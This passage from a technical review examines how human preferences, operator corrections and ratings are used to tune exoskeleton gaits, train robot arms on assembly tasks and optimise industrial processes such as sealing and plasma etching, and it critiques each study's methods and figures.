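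By comparison, the AI Clinician chooses one of 25 doses in each of 750 states, and specifying one such policy takes almost 3,500 bits. A reward function with a few terms can be much shorter, but turning it into a policy requires a transition model or live trials. Atalante's engineers had already solved the sequential part of the problem. Its controller moves the joints and keeps the machine balanced from moment to moment, and the user's answers only set a handful of numbers that stay fixed during the walk.

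### Avoiding gaits that the user would refuse

A program that searches for a user's favourite gait soon stops offering bad ones. To learn how the user feels about all gaits, the program has to try many more of them, and some will feel unsafe. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) developed Region of Interest Active Learning (*ROIAL*) for this situation.

After each walk, the user labels the gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good" and can also compare it with the previous gait. "Very bad" means that the user felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that they never want to repeat the gait, while "bad" means that they disliked it but felt safe. A label can provide up to 2 bits of information and a comparison up to 1, but Li and colleagues expect labels to be noisier because a user has to remember all earlier gaits to apply them consistently.

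Before each walk, the program considers only gaits for which

estimated liking + λ × uncertainty > b,

where b is the boundary between "very bad" and "bad", and the researchers choose λ. A negative λ is cautious and rules out gaits about which little is known. A positive λ allows them until there is evidence against them.

If b = 0 and λ = 0.45, a gait with an estimated liking of −0.3 and an uncertainty of 1 has a sum of −0.3 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.15. This is above b, so the program may try the gait. If the user then labels a similar gait "very bad", the estimate might fall to −0.5 and the uncertainty to 0.4. The sum is now −0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4 = −0.32, so the program avoids the gait. With λ = −0.45, the program would have excluded this gait from the start, and even one with an estimate of +0.3 and an uncertainty of 1.

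Among the gaits that remain, the program picks the one that should provide the most information about the user's preferences. It calculates this by taking the uncertainty about the user's answer and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the user's preferences were known exactly. If two equally plausible sets of preferences predict opposite answers to a comparison, each with probability 0.9, the answer provides about half a bit of information on average. The program avoids comparing gaits that feel the same, because the user would find the comparison hard and the answer would provide no information.

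In simulations, a λ of −0.45 reduced the number of very bad gaits without making the predictions for the other gaits worse. But Li and colleagues used +0.45 in the trials with people because they considered an occasional bad gait tolerable, whereas most research on safe exploration treats every unsafe action as a catastrophe. Their choice is the opposite of the pessimism used for sepsis, and it makes sense only because the user can stop the machine within seconds. With this setting, the program has to offer some very bad gaits before it can learn where they are, and they don't report how many the users walked with.

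Three people without disabilities tested gaits drawn from 1,750 combinations of step length, step duration, and sideways and forward tilt of the pelvis. After 30 walks, the program predicted their labels for ten new gaits, excluding any it predicted would be very bad. Most predictions were within one category of the user's label, but this is a lenient standard when there are only four categories. If the predictions were spread evenly over "bad", "neutral" and "good", about two thirds of randomly chosen labels would also be within one category.

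The results show preferences that a search for the favourite way of walking would miss. All three users strongly disliked the smallest pelvis tilts, but they disagreed about step length and duration.

### Trials with people who have paraplegia

The exoskeleton is meant for people who cannot walk, although able-bodied volunteers are convenient for testing. *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices* (Tucker, 2023) describes trials with two people who have complete motor paraplegia, meaning they cannot move their legs at all. Such users may also have little feeling in their legs, so they may have to judge a gait largely by how it moves the upper body.

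*User-aligned and Robust Bipedal Locomotion* (Li, 2026) reports that the two people first had two-hour sessions with ROIAL, which mapped their preferences, and then two-hour sessions with LineCoSpar, which searched for the settings they liked best. The settings included step length, steps per minute and an offset of the body's centre of mass.

The maps from the first sessions were similar, but the final gaits differed. One person ended with steps of 11 centimetres at 74 steps a minute and an offset of half a centimetre, and the other with steps of 13 centimetres at 80 steps a minute and no offset. Their speeds were therefore about 8 and 10 metres a minute. (The thesis prints the step lengths as 0.11 and 0.13 centimetres, evidently a slip for metres.) With only two people, it is hard to say how much of the difference reflects taste rather than noise in the answers.

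Comparing ways of walking takes each person four hours or more, which is a lot to ask of someone who needs help getting into the exoskeleton. It could still be worthwhile for someone who will use the same exoskeleton for years, provided their preferred way of walking stays the same.

### Hip and ankle devices

More recent studies have mostly used lighter devices that help people who can already walk. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), eight healthy people compared pairs of assistance patterns from a hip exoskeleton. When the researchers later tested each person's preferred pattern against a slightly altered one, the choices remained consistent. This test is harder than comparing the preferred pattern with random alternatives because the two patterns are so similar.

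The assistance pattern a user prefers at one walking speed may not suit another, so *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) studies how preferences change with the conditions. Six healthy adults tried 101 patterns of ankle assistance at each of three treadmill speeds and judged whether each would be acceptable for continued walking. Each person completed 303 trials, ten times as many as in the LineCoSpar study. At about 100 seconds per trial, this would take more than eight hours, although treadmill trials may be much shorter.

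One way to reduce the burden is to collect preferences and train a model of the user before the search begins. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) argues that this only shifts the burden, because someone still has to provide the large dataset. It also describes a method that uses the smallest difference a person can notice to avoid wasting trials on settings that feel the same.

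Stairs and rough ground make the problem harder because the best assistance depends on the terrain, so fixed settings may not be enough. The survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026) lists using preferences to learn policies that adapt to the terrain as an open challenge, along with getting good results from fewer trials.

### Tired users, changing tastes and long-term benefit

According to the same survey, giving preferences tires users quickly. Tiredness can affect their answers as well as limit how many they give. If a user judges each walk a little more harshly than the last, later gaits will lose comparisons they should have won. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the gaits may have biased their users' labels. Repeating some early comparisons in reverse order at the end of a session would show how large the effect is, though it would require a few more walks.

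Preferences can also change as the user learns to walk in the machine. LineCoSpar's volunteers were all beginners, so they gave their first answers after only a few minutes of walking in it. In the ROIAL trial, sideways tilt and step duration most influenced the two experienced users' ratings, while forward tilt most influenced the newcomer's. This difference might be due to experience or to ordinary variation among the three people.

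The LineCoSpar paper leaves preferences that change over time to future work. CoSpar's model can treat some answers as noisier than others, so a program could give old answers less weight. But if an answer lost half its weight every ten walks, 29 comparisons would count for only about 13 fresh ones. A short new session every few months, starting from the previous favourite, might be a better use of the user's time.

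Comfort during a walk of a minute or two is also a poor guide to long-term benefit. Small studies have linked repeated exoskeleton walking to less pain, less spasticity and better bowel function, but users cannot feel these effects while comparing two gaits. A comfortable gait might also load a joint badly over months, and in rehabilitation, the assistance that feels best could be the kind that works the patient's own muscles least. None of the Atalante trials described here followed users long enough to check for either problem. Until a trial does, a therapist could limit the search to medically acceptable gaits and let the user choose among them.

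## Operators and co-workers who teach factory robots

An exoskeleton user tells the program which of two walks felt better. A robot arm's operator can also take over the controls and show the program what it should have done. Co-workers who share the factory floor with robots but never steer them can at most say whether a robot came too close. Researchers have collected feedback from both operators and co-workers while robots were moving, but so far real robots have learned the skills described here only from operators' corrections.

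### How a correction enters training

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained robot arms on assembly tasks. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns by trial and error on the real arm while an operator watches.

Before training, the operator steers the arm through the task 20 to 30 times. The operator also spends around five minutes recording about 200 examples of a completed task and 1,000 of an incomplete one. A classifier learns to distinguish the two using camera images, usually with more than 95% accuracy. It then supplies the reward, which is 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else.

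During training, the policy chooses a movement ten times a second. When the arm gets stuck or is about to do something it cannot recover from, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves and twists in every direction. The operator controls the arm until they let go of the knob.

The program keeps two collections of data. One contains the demonstrations and corrections, and the other contains everything that happened during training, including the corrections. Every update of the policy draws half its examples from each collection. The memory-card task, for instance, involved 20 demonstrations of up to 100 movements each and 32,000 movements during training. If 2,000 of the training movements were corrections, the first collection would hold 4,000 movements, and the program would use each corrected movement nine times as often as one of the policy's own.

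The program estimates how likely each movement is to lead to success, and how soon, then shifts the policy towards movements with higher estimates. The policy can therefore abandon an operator's clumsy correction once the program finds a better movement. An older method, HG-DAgger, trains the policy to imitate all the corrections, including clumsy ones.

Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against the operator repeatedly taking over for a long time and finishing the task. This causes the program to overestimate the value of earlier situations, probably because it counts the operator's successes as the policy's.

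### Twelve skills in 24 hours of training

HIL-SERL learned twelve skills and succeeded in all 100 test trials of each. The table compares it with HG-DAgger on seven of them. Both methods had the same number of training episodes and a similar number of corrections.

| Task | Hours of training | Success of HG-DAgger | Seconds per task, HG-DAgger | Seconds per task, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
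| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Fitting the top panel of a shelf | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Threading a timing belt onto pulleys | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

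Luo and colleagues summarize the training time as 1 to 2.5 hours, but training on the timing belt took 6 hours. Training all twelve skills took just under 24 hours in total, including pauses and computing time.

A robot that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. At 4.8 seconds per memory card, a robot could insert 750 cards an hour, so a 3% failure rate would mean about 22 failures an hour. The tests were also fairly orderly, with starting positions that varied by a few centimetres at most and the memory card already in the robot's grip. The robot did cope with some surprises, such as a motherboard that moved during insertion or a person forcing the gripper open, but Luo and colleagues did not test it in an unstructured workplace.

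The corrections made a large difference on the harder tasks. Without them, the robot's success rate was only 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard panel, even with 200 demonstrations. On a third task, flipping an object in a pan, it reached 100% without corrections. Without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

An operator has to attend the whole training run, which takes about two hours per skill on average. The operator steers the robot often at first, but the share of time spent steering falls to zero in Luo and colleagues' plots. They don't give the total steering time in minutes. For some tasks, a person also has to put the parts back after every attempt.

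Luo and colleagues suggest that HIL-SERL would suit factories that make many different products in small batches. However, it learns every new task from scratch. Two hours of an operator's time may be acceptable for a part that the factory will make for months, but would be harder to justify for a batch that a worker could assemble by hand in an afternoon.

### Limits on force

A robot that learns by trial and error will sometimes push a part in the wrong direction, so the arm's controller limits how hard it can push. The controller acts like a spring and damper between the arm's current position and the policy's target position, and it updates the force 1,000 times a second.

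Suppose the spring has a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and the policy asks for a position 10 centimetres inside a solid part. The spring would press with 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms. Luo and colleagues prevent this by capping the distance that the controller takes into account at Δ. The total force can then never exceed

k_p · Δ + 2 · k_d · Δ · f,

where k_p is the stiffness, k_d the damping and f the number of updates per second. With a cap of 1 centimetre, the spring in this example contributes at most 20 newtons. A softer spring would also reduce the force, but it would make the arm less accurate.

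In one test, the robot assembled several components on a computer motherboard, and the computer then started normally. The cap protects delicate parts and the arm from hard collisions. Luo and colleagues do not evaluate whether it also protects people.

These precautions make live trials acceptable on a test bench, where a failed attempt wastes a few seconds and perhaps ruins a memory card. A controller could not limit the harm from a wrong dose in the same way.

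### What a correction adds to a comparison

A correction can carry far more information than an answer to a preference query, which provides at most one bit. In many of Luo and colleagues' tasks, a movement has six components, three for direction and three for rotation. Even if the operator distinguished only four levels of each, one movement would carry up to 12 bits, and a two-second correction, which consists of 20 movements, would carry up to 240. The actual amount is much lower because consecutive movements are nearly alike, but it probably still exceeds one bit.

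A correction also shows when something went wrong. If an operator compares two failed attempts to insert a memory card and prefers the second, the program has to work out which of up to 200 movements made the difference. An operator who takes over just as the card begins to tilt shows the program where in the sequence the problem began.

The third advantage, which matters most for coverage, is that a correction also adds to the records, unlike an answer to a preference query. When an operator steers the arm out of a jam, the program records what the parts did, which gives it examples of situations that the policy might not have reached by itself for hours.

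An operator who corrects a robot has to be there at the right moment. A jam lasts a few seconds, and the correction makes sense only while the arm is jammed. A program can collect 200 preference queries for an expert to answer in one sitting, but corrections can't be saved up this way. The operator also has to be able to do the task with the controls, whereas a person can compare two attempts without being able to perform either. For example, the people who taught a simulated robot to do backflips in Christiano and colleagues' study only had to recognise a good backflip.

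Some tasks happen too fast for an operator to correct the robot mid-motion. In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower. The robot learned from 30 demonstrations and a person's verdict after each attempt. After an hour and a quarter of training, it succeeded in all 100 trials.

### Longer tasks with a larger model

HIL-SERL trains a small neural network for a task that lasts seconds. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied corrections to a much larger model and to tasks that take minutes. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements and that had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many different robots.

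The robot attempts a task such as folding a cardboard box, and an expert operator watches some of the attempts and takes over when necessary. Afterwards, people label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network uses these labels to predict how many steps remain until success. The program then works out the *advantage* of the robot's recent movements. Leaving out some scaling, this is

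predicted steps before − predicted steps after − steps taken.

Suppose the network predicts that 300 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 220. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is 30. If the second prediction had been 290, the advantage would have been −40.

The program labels each movement in the training data with a short text for positive or negative advantage (above or below a threshold for the task). It trains the model on all the data, good and bad. In use, the model always receives the positive label, so it produces the sort of movement that went better than expected.

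Amin and colleagues label every correction as positive, whatever the prediction. They justify this by assuming that experts always make good corrections, although they also write that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. Their method therefore treats a poor correction as an example to follow, whereas HIL-SERL can learn that it was poor.

For the boxes, the robots made 600 attempts on their own and 360 with an operator's help, and the program then retrained the model. This happened twice, for a total of 1,920 attempts, including 720 with corrections. The tests allowed ten minutes per box, and if training attempts also took that long, the operators would have spent 120 hours on the attempts with corrections. That is 60 times the average for one of HIL-SERL's skills, though folding and labelling a box is a much longer job. Because the program collects a large batch before retraining,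 the operators work in two blocks with a break between them.

After the second round, the robots completed about twice as many boxes per hour as before training, although the first round had made them slower. They folded the box successfully about 90% of the time and labelled it correctly about as often. Most failures occurred because time ran out. For folding varied laundry and making espresso, the training more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company also ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso and used it in a factory to assemble boxes for real packaging.

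How much of this came from the corrections is unclear. The robots also improved at folding T-shirts and shorts without corrections, completing about 50% more items per hour after two rounds of 300 attempts. In a stricter test, in which the shirt's collar had to face up, 1,200 attempts without corrections brought the success rate to 97%. Amin and colleagues' main experiments do not include a run on boxes without corrections, which would have shown what the operators added.

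They see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and to help when the robot would not find a solution alone. An operator cannot easily teach the robot to work a little faster by interrupting it, so the robot has to learn such refinements from its own attempts. People still have to label the results and set up each new attempt.

### Corrections in 2026

More recent research aims to learn more from each correction. Like HIL-SERL, *ReF-HIL* (2026) combines demonstrations with corrections, but it changes how the program estimates the value of movements close to those the operator chose. It was tested on five real tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects, using 20 demonstrations followed by corrections through a SpaceMouse. As in Luo and colleagues' work, the evaluation measured human intervention as well as success and speed. This is useful because two methods with the same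 success rate can require very different amounts of work from an operator.

*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) reviews several systems in which people help a robot while it learns. One bases human assistance on how uncertain the policy is, which could free the operator from watching constantly. Another learns from corrections how to recover from errors during long tasks. A third fine-tunes a large robot model and uses interventions to steer it away from poor movements. The paper criticises these systems for applying reinforcement learning to the entire task. Moving a hand towards a part is easy to program without it, so an operator's time might be better spent on the moment of contact.

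### What studies of co-workers have measured

A worker who sorts parts beside a mobile robot cannot also steer it, but the worker's judgement matters because a robot that never hits anyone can still pass close enough to make people uneasy. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center's institute for AI safety and security looked at how researchers have collected such judgements.

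The review included 20 publications from 199 screened records dated 2020 to 2025. Studies qualified only if they had real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the people. Seven collected preferences, seven collected ratings, and four used corrections, which in this review include signals that the robot did something wrong as well as taking over the controls.

Ten of the studies had fewer than 25 participants, and Coroiu and colleagues list only five larger ones. The participants in those five did not represent the people who would work with the robots. Only three of the 20 publications concerned industrial robots. One publication measured how safe people felt and one measured trust, but the studies focused mostly on satisfaction, mental workload and the number of answers collected.

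Coroiu and colleagues also conclude that human feedback alone could not produce a good policy. Many researchers first trained the robot in simulation or on simulated labels, then used people's answers to adjust it.

### Ratings on request and by choice

The review led to an experiment in virtual reality. Each participant wore a headset and sorted crates by colour while standing in a simulated workshop. A humanoid robot brought the crates, took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt and crossed the paths of two other robots on the way. An automatic stop prevented collisions by keeping the robot at least a metre from everyone else.

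Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to the belt. The other 23 could open it whenever they liked. The session lasted up to 15 minutes, and everyone then filled in questionnaires about how safe and in control they had felt and how demanding the work had been.

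| | Prompted | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Ratings per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive ratings | 93% | 78% |

Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference in mental workload, but their experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The estimated difference was −0.15 on a normalised scale, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to 0.48. Their conclusion that prompting provides more data without more effort is therefore too strong in its claim about effort.

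The voluntary ratings followed people's feelings of safety more closely than the prompted ratings did. For each one-unit increase in perceived safety on the questionnaire, the estimated log-odds of a thumbs-up rose by about 0.07 in the prompted group and 1.07 in the voluntary group. The difference was 1.0 (95% interval 0.13 to 1.9).

In the voluntary group, each additional unit of perceived safety therefore multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9. If a typical participant gave 78% positive ratings, someone who felt one unit less safe would give about 55%. In the prompted group, the same difference would lower the share from 93% to about 92.5%, which is far too small a change for a program to detect.

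This result may be less precise than it appears. The statistical model accounts for the two questionnaires on safety and control, but not for other lasting differences between people, such as a habit of always pressing thumbs-up. The voluntary participants differed from one another more than chance alone would produce with about five ratings each. If the questionnaires do not explain that variation, the interval should be wider, and its lower end is already close to zero.

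### Why more answers carried less information

The prompted group gave about 194 ratings in total, around 14 of them negative. The voluntary group gave fewer ratings, about 121, but around 27 were negative, so it reported roughly twice as many problems.

Each rating carries at most 0.37 bits of information when 93% of ratings are positive, as with prompted participants, and at most 0.76 bits when 78% are, as with voluntary participants. A prompted participant's 9.2 ratings could therefore supply up to 3.4 bits, and a voluntary participant's 5.2 ratings up to 4.0. These are upper limits, since some people will have pressed the wrong button or answered without much thought.

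Timing is the likely cause. The prompt appeared just after the robot had successfully delivered a crate, not necessarily when it had come close to anybody. If the robot had brushed past the participant a minute earlier, the discomfort may have faded by the time the question appeared. Someone who can open the question at any time can respond while the discomfort is fresh. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that tying the prompt to a completed delivery may have encouraged positive answers.

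They also criticise the wording. Because the automatic stop prevented every collision, the distance was always literally "sufficient", even if it felt too small. Asking whether the robot had come uncomfortably close might have brought out more negative answers in both groups.

For physical danger, the case for voluntary ratings is weaker than Coroiu and colleagues suggest. They measured danger by how soon the robot would have hit the participant on its current course, using the most threatening moment in the five seconds before each rating. They describe the voluntary ratings as more sensitive to danger, but the interval for the difference includes zero (−0.01 to 0.35). Their averages also imply that a thumbs-up counts as 1. If so, the difference runs against their claim, because greater danger went with slightly fewer positive ratings in the prompted group and made almost no difference in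 the voluntary group.

The participants were staff volunteers from two of the institute's sites, with an average age of 33. They may be more at ease with robots than warehouse workers are, and 15 minutes is too short for anyone to get used to a robot or tired of it. The researchers excluded another four people who completed the session but gave no ratings. If most of them belonged to the voluntary group, as seems likely, the comparison leaves out the main weakness of voluntary feedback, which is that a program cannot tell whether a silent worker is content, is busy or has forgotten the button.

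Coroiu and colleagues did not use the ratings to train a robot. The game engine's navigation software steered the robot throughout, so participants' answers did not affect how it moved. The experiment shows which ratings agreed better with a questionnaire, but not which would produce a better policy. About 40 negative ratings from at most 11 hours of work would also be little data for learning when a robot is too close, especially because a thumbs-down does not indicate what the robot should have done instead.

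Prompting for a rating just after the robot passes close to someone could probably recover much of the advantage of voluntary ratings. The robot already measures this distance, so the measurement could trigger the prompt. Workers could still have a button for anything the sensors missed.

### Reading feedback from brain signals

Pressing any button to give feedback interrupts the work, but feedback can also be read from brain activity. When people see somebody make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses this response to calculate part of a robot's reward. A neural network estimates the probability p that the person has just noticed an error, and the program adds a reward based on 1 − p to the usual rewards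 for success and penalties for collisions.

The signals came from an earlier study in which 12 people watched a real robot. Kim and colleagues replayed the recordings while a simulated arm learned to move a can past several obstacles. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time. It never succeeded with only the basic rewards and penalties, and it succeeded 54% of the time with a detailed reward designed by hand.

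The 12 people never saw the simulated arm, so a computer had to match their brain recordings to the arm's actions before the recordings could be used as feedback on its mistakes. The results therefore show that a program can learn from feedback as noisy as real brain signals, but the judgements were closer to simulated labels than to people's assessments of the arm.

For most participants, the network recognised errors with an accuracy of 70% to 90%. That may not be enough in a factory, where a competent robot seldom makes a mistake. If 5% of its movements were errors and the network correctly classified 80% of both errors and correct movements, only about one alarm in six would be genuine. The worker would also have to wear a cap of electrodes all day.

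## Engineers who tune production processes by comparison

Process engineers judge what a machine has made. The quality of a bead of sealant, an etched hole or a batch of chemicals depends on settings such as speed, temperature and pressure. As with courses of treatment, it is often easier to pick the better of two results than to score each one. Many of these results also last, unlike a walk in an exoskeleton, so the engineer can keep the best part so far and compare each new one with it.

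The settings usually stay fixed during a run, so tuning them is a preference-based optimisation problem rather than a reinforcement learning one. The engineer may run live trials, but each one uses material and machine time.

### How GLISp picks the next setting

Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, describe the method now known as GLISp. The program fits a smooth function to the engineer's comparisons, with lower values for better results. The function is a sum of bumps, one centred on each setting already tried. With one common shape of bump, it is

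f(x) = Σ βᵢ / (1 + rᵢ⁴),

where rᵢ is the distance from x to the i-th setting tried and βᵢ is the weight of that bump. The program looks for the smallest weights that give each preferred setting a value at least σ lower than the setting it beat. An engineer's contradictory answers can make this impossible, so the program may break some of these conditions at a penalty.

It then picks the setting with the lowest value of

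f(x)/(range of f over the settings tried) − δ · z(x), where z(x) = arctan(1 / Σ(1/rᵢ⁴)).

The term z is zero at settings already tried and grows with distance from them. The user chooses δ, which determines how strongly the program favours unexplored settings.

Suppose a robot can apply sealant at 20 to 100 millimetres per second. The sealant piles up if the robot moves too slowly, and there is too little if it moves too fast. The engineer has tried 20, 40 and 60, and preferred 40 to 20 and then 60 to 40. This example measures distances in steps of 20 millimetres per second, whereas the real program rescales every setting to run from −1 to 1. With σ = 1, the weights are 1.06, 0 and −1.06, and the function is 1 at 20, 0 at 40 and −1 at 60, a range of 2. The table shows four candidates for the next trial.

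| Speed, mm per second | f | z | Total with δ = 0.3 | Total with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.82 | 0.03 | −0.42 | −0.44 |
| 70 | −0.97 | 0.06 | −0.51 | −0.55 |
| 80 | −0.52 | 0.75 | −0.48 | −1.01 |
| 100 | −0.06 | 1.49 | −0.48 | −1.52 |

Of these four, the program picks 70, a small step beyond the best speed so far, when δ is 0.3. When δ is 1, it picks 100, the far end of the range. The engineer compares the new bead with the one made at 60, and the program fits the function again. Each round takes one new trial and one comparison.

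Unlike the Gaussian process in the exoskeleton trials, this function doesn't estimate its uncertainty, so the program uses distance instead. GLISp is also faster, averaging between 1 and 68 seconds of computing on ten test problems, compared with 13 to 306 for a Gaussian-process method. The difference hardly matters in a factory if a trial takes hours. Bemporad and Piga warn against using the function to predict preferences far from the settings tried, because its only purpose is to guide the search to a good setting.

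A formula supplied all the answers in their tests. In one test, the program adjusted weights that set how readily an image classifier chose each of four categories. The formula's scores included random errors of up to 15% to imitate an inconsistent person. After 40 trials, the cost of misclassified images was 2,244, compared with 2,585 for equal weights and 2,201 for the best possible weights, so the search had closed almost 90% of the gap.

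### Tuning controllers

In *Preference-based MPC calibration*, Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) used GLISp with a human judge to tune model predictive controllers. These controllers repeatedly predict how a plant will respond and choose the inputs with the best predicted result. An engineer has to decide how often such a controller acts, how far ahead it predicts and how strongly it avoids abrupt changes.

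The first task was a simulated chemical reactor with these three settings. The controller had to lower the concentration of an ingredient from 8.56 to 2 kilomoles per cubic metre within two days, without large swings in the coolant temperature. Zhu compared the graphs herself. After 50 trials and 49 comparisons, the reactor performed about as well as it did after a 50-trial automatic search that used a written formula. That search's total excludes the trials the researchers needed to get the formula right.

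In the second task, a simulated car had to overtake another. Tuning its controller's five settings again took 50 trials and 49 comparisons. The researchers tried several times to write a formula for good overtaking and failed, so they had no automatic search to measure the result against. The chosen controller acts every 0.085 seconds, the shortest interval allowed, and its slowest calculation took 0.0808 seconds, so a computer 6% slower would miss the deadline. Zhu had given the deadline priority over everything else, but a comparison records only which controller is better, not how narrowly it meets the deadline.

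### Sealing and pushing with real robots

In *Pairwise Preferences-Based Optimization of a Path-Based Velocity Planner in Robotic Sealing Tasks* (2021), Roveda, Maggioni and colleagues tested GLISp on a real robot arm with a sealing gun. The arm has to slow down in tight curves but can go faster on straight lines. Eight settings determined its behaviour, seven for speed and one for maximum acceleration.

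An expert operator compared the first five beads with one another, and each later bead with the best so far. If the operator compared every pair among the first five, the 20 trials took 25 comparisons. The operator also judged each bead acceptable or unacceptable on six criteria, such as vibration and evenness in tight curves. This added 120 judgements, so comparisons were only a small part of the operator's feedback to the program.

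Trial 19 produced the best bead. Roveda and colleagues measured its thickness at 60 points. They did the same for a bead made after someone tuned the same settings by hand in 30 trials, and for one the robot made by copying an operator's demonstration. The target thickness was 5 millimetres, the width of the nozzle.

| Method | Mean thickness, mm | Standard deviation, mm |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a demonstration | 3.3 | 1.6 |
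| Tuning by hand, 30 trials | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Tuning by comparison, 20 trials | 4.7 | 0.3 |

This is a large improvement, although the person tuning by hand stopped once the quality was acceptable. Because the deviation from 5 millimetres could be measured, a program could have minimised it without asking anybody, provided that someone measured 60 points after each trial or bought a scanner. Here, comparisons were useful because they avoided that work or expense, not because they captured something nobody can measure.

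De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025), in *How to Capture Human Preference*, examined how well an expert's formula matches the same expert's choices. At Ghent University, a robot pushed a block to a target, and a program tuned four settings with Gaussian-process methods. Each run had 15 comparisons and 30 trials. The expert cared about speed, accuracy and smooth movement, and the first formula was

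0.1 × time + 1 × squared distance from the target + 1 × roughness of the movement.

The expert's choices did not fit this formula, so the researchers changed the weights to 0.035, 7.5 and 11. Relative to time, the weight on accuracy rose about 21-fold and the weight on smoothness about 31-fold. Even with the new weights, the expert sometimes preferred the push with the worse score. One slow push that needed a large correction at the end scored well because the formula did not penalise late corrections.

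De Witte and colleagues then fitted a function to all the expert's comparisons and used it to find settings automatically. They report that the resulting pushes scored better on this function than those from the preference searches, as expected, because the automatic search was minimising it. The expert's assessment of the new pushes also agreed with the function, which is better evidence, although the researchers give no figure for this agreement.

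The function also scores settings rather than results, so if the floor becomes slippery or a tool wears down, the same settings will produce a different push and the expert will have to compare again. A function that scored measured results would stay useful for longer. *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (2025) partly addresses this by adding sensor data to the comparisons, such as a vehicle's vertical acceleration and pitch.

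| Task | Settings | Trials | Comparisons | Judge | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 3 | 40 | 39 | Formula | Software |
| Chemical reactor | 3 | 50 | 49 | Researcher | Simulated |
| Overtaking car | 5 | 50 | 49 | Researcher | Simulated |
| Applying sealant | 8 | 20 | About 25 | Expert operator | Real, test rig |
| Pushing a block | 4 | 30 per run | 15 per run | Expert | Real, laboratory |

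### Engineers and algorithms on a simulated etching process

Unlike these studies, *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) put a price on a trial. The researchers work for Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and published the study in *Nature*. The task was a step in making computer chips: etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. A recipe is a combination of 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flow.

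The experiment took place in a simulator because real wafers and machines vary too much for a fair contest. Players submitted one or more recipes at a time and received six measurements and a picture of each hole. They had to keep trying until all six measurements met the target. Each recipe cost a nominal $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success.

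Six engineers took part. Three were seniors who had each worked in the field for over seven years, and the other three were juniors in their first year. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. All six engineers improved quickly at first, then slowed down when they had to get every measurement right at once.

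Kanarik and colleagues ran three Bayesian optimisation algorithms 100 times each. These algorithms fit a statistical model to earlier results and use it to choose the next recipe. The team then gave the best engineer's early results to an algorithm, which took over completely. They tested five handover points, from A (earliest) to E (latest). The engineer also narrowed the range of each setting for the algorithm.

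| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Best engineer alone | 105,000 dollars |
| Algorithms alone | Cheaper than the engineer in 13 of 300 runs |
| Engineer, then algorithm from point A | Cheaper in 20%, 42% or 43% of runs, depending on the algorithm |
| Engineer, then best algorithm from point C | Median of 52,000 dollars |

The researchers normally stopped an algorithm once it had spent as much as the engineer, but they let one run continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

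The algorithms started at a disadvantage. Each began with 32 random recipes, costing at least 33,000 dollars, before it chose any itself. It then submitted one recipe at a time, at 2,000 dollars each, while the engineers submitted an average of four per batch, at 1,250 dollars each. An algorithm could therefore choose at most 36 recipes before it had spent as much as the engineer.

Point C was the best handover point for all three algorithms. An earlier handover gave the algorithm too little information about where to search, while a later one meant paying for trials that an algorithm would have chosen better. In this experiment, the engineer's experience was most useful during rough tuning, and the algorithm did better at the final adjustments.

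The narrowed ranges alone seem to have helped a great deal. They raised a random recipe's chance of success from 0.003% to 0.27%. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that random guessing within those ranges would have beaten the engineer 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the best algorithm without help. An expert who states a few limits can save a program many trials, as with the clinicians who named four hazards in sepsis treatment.

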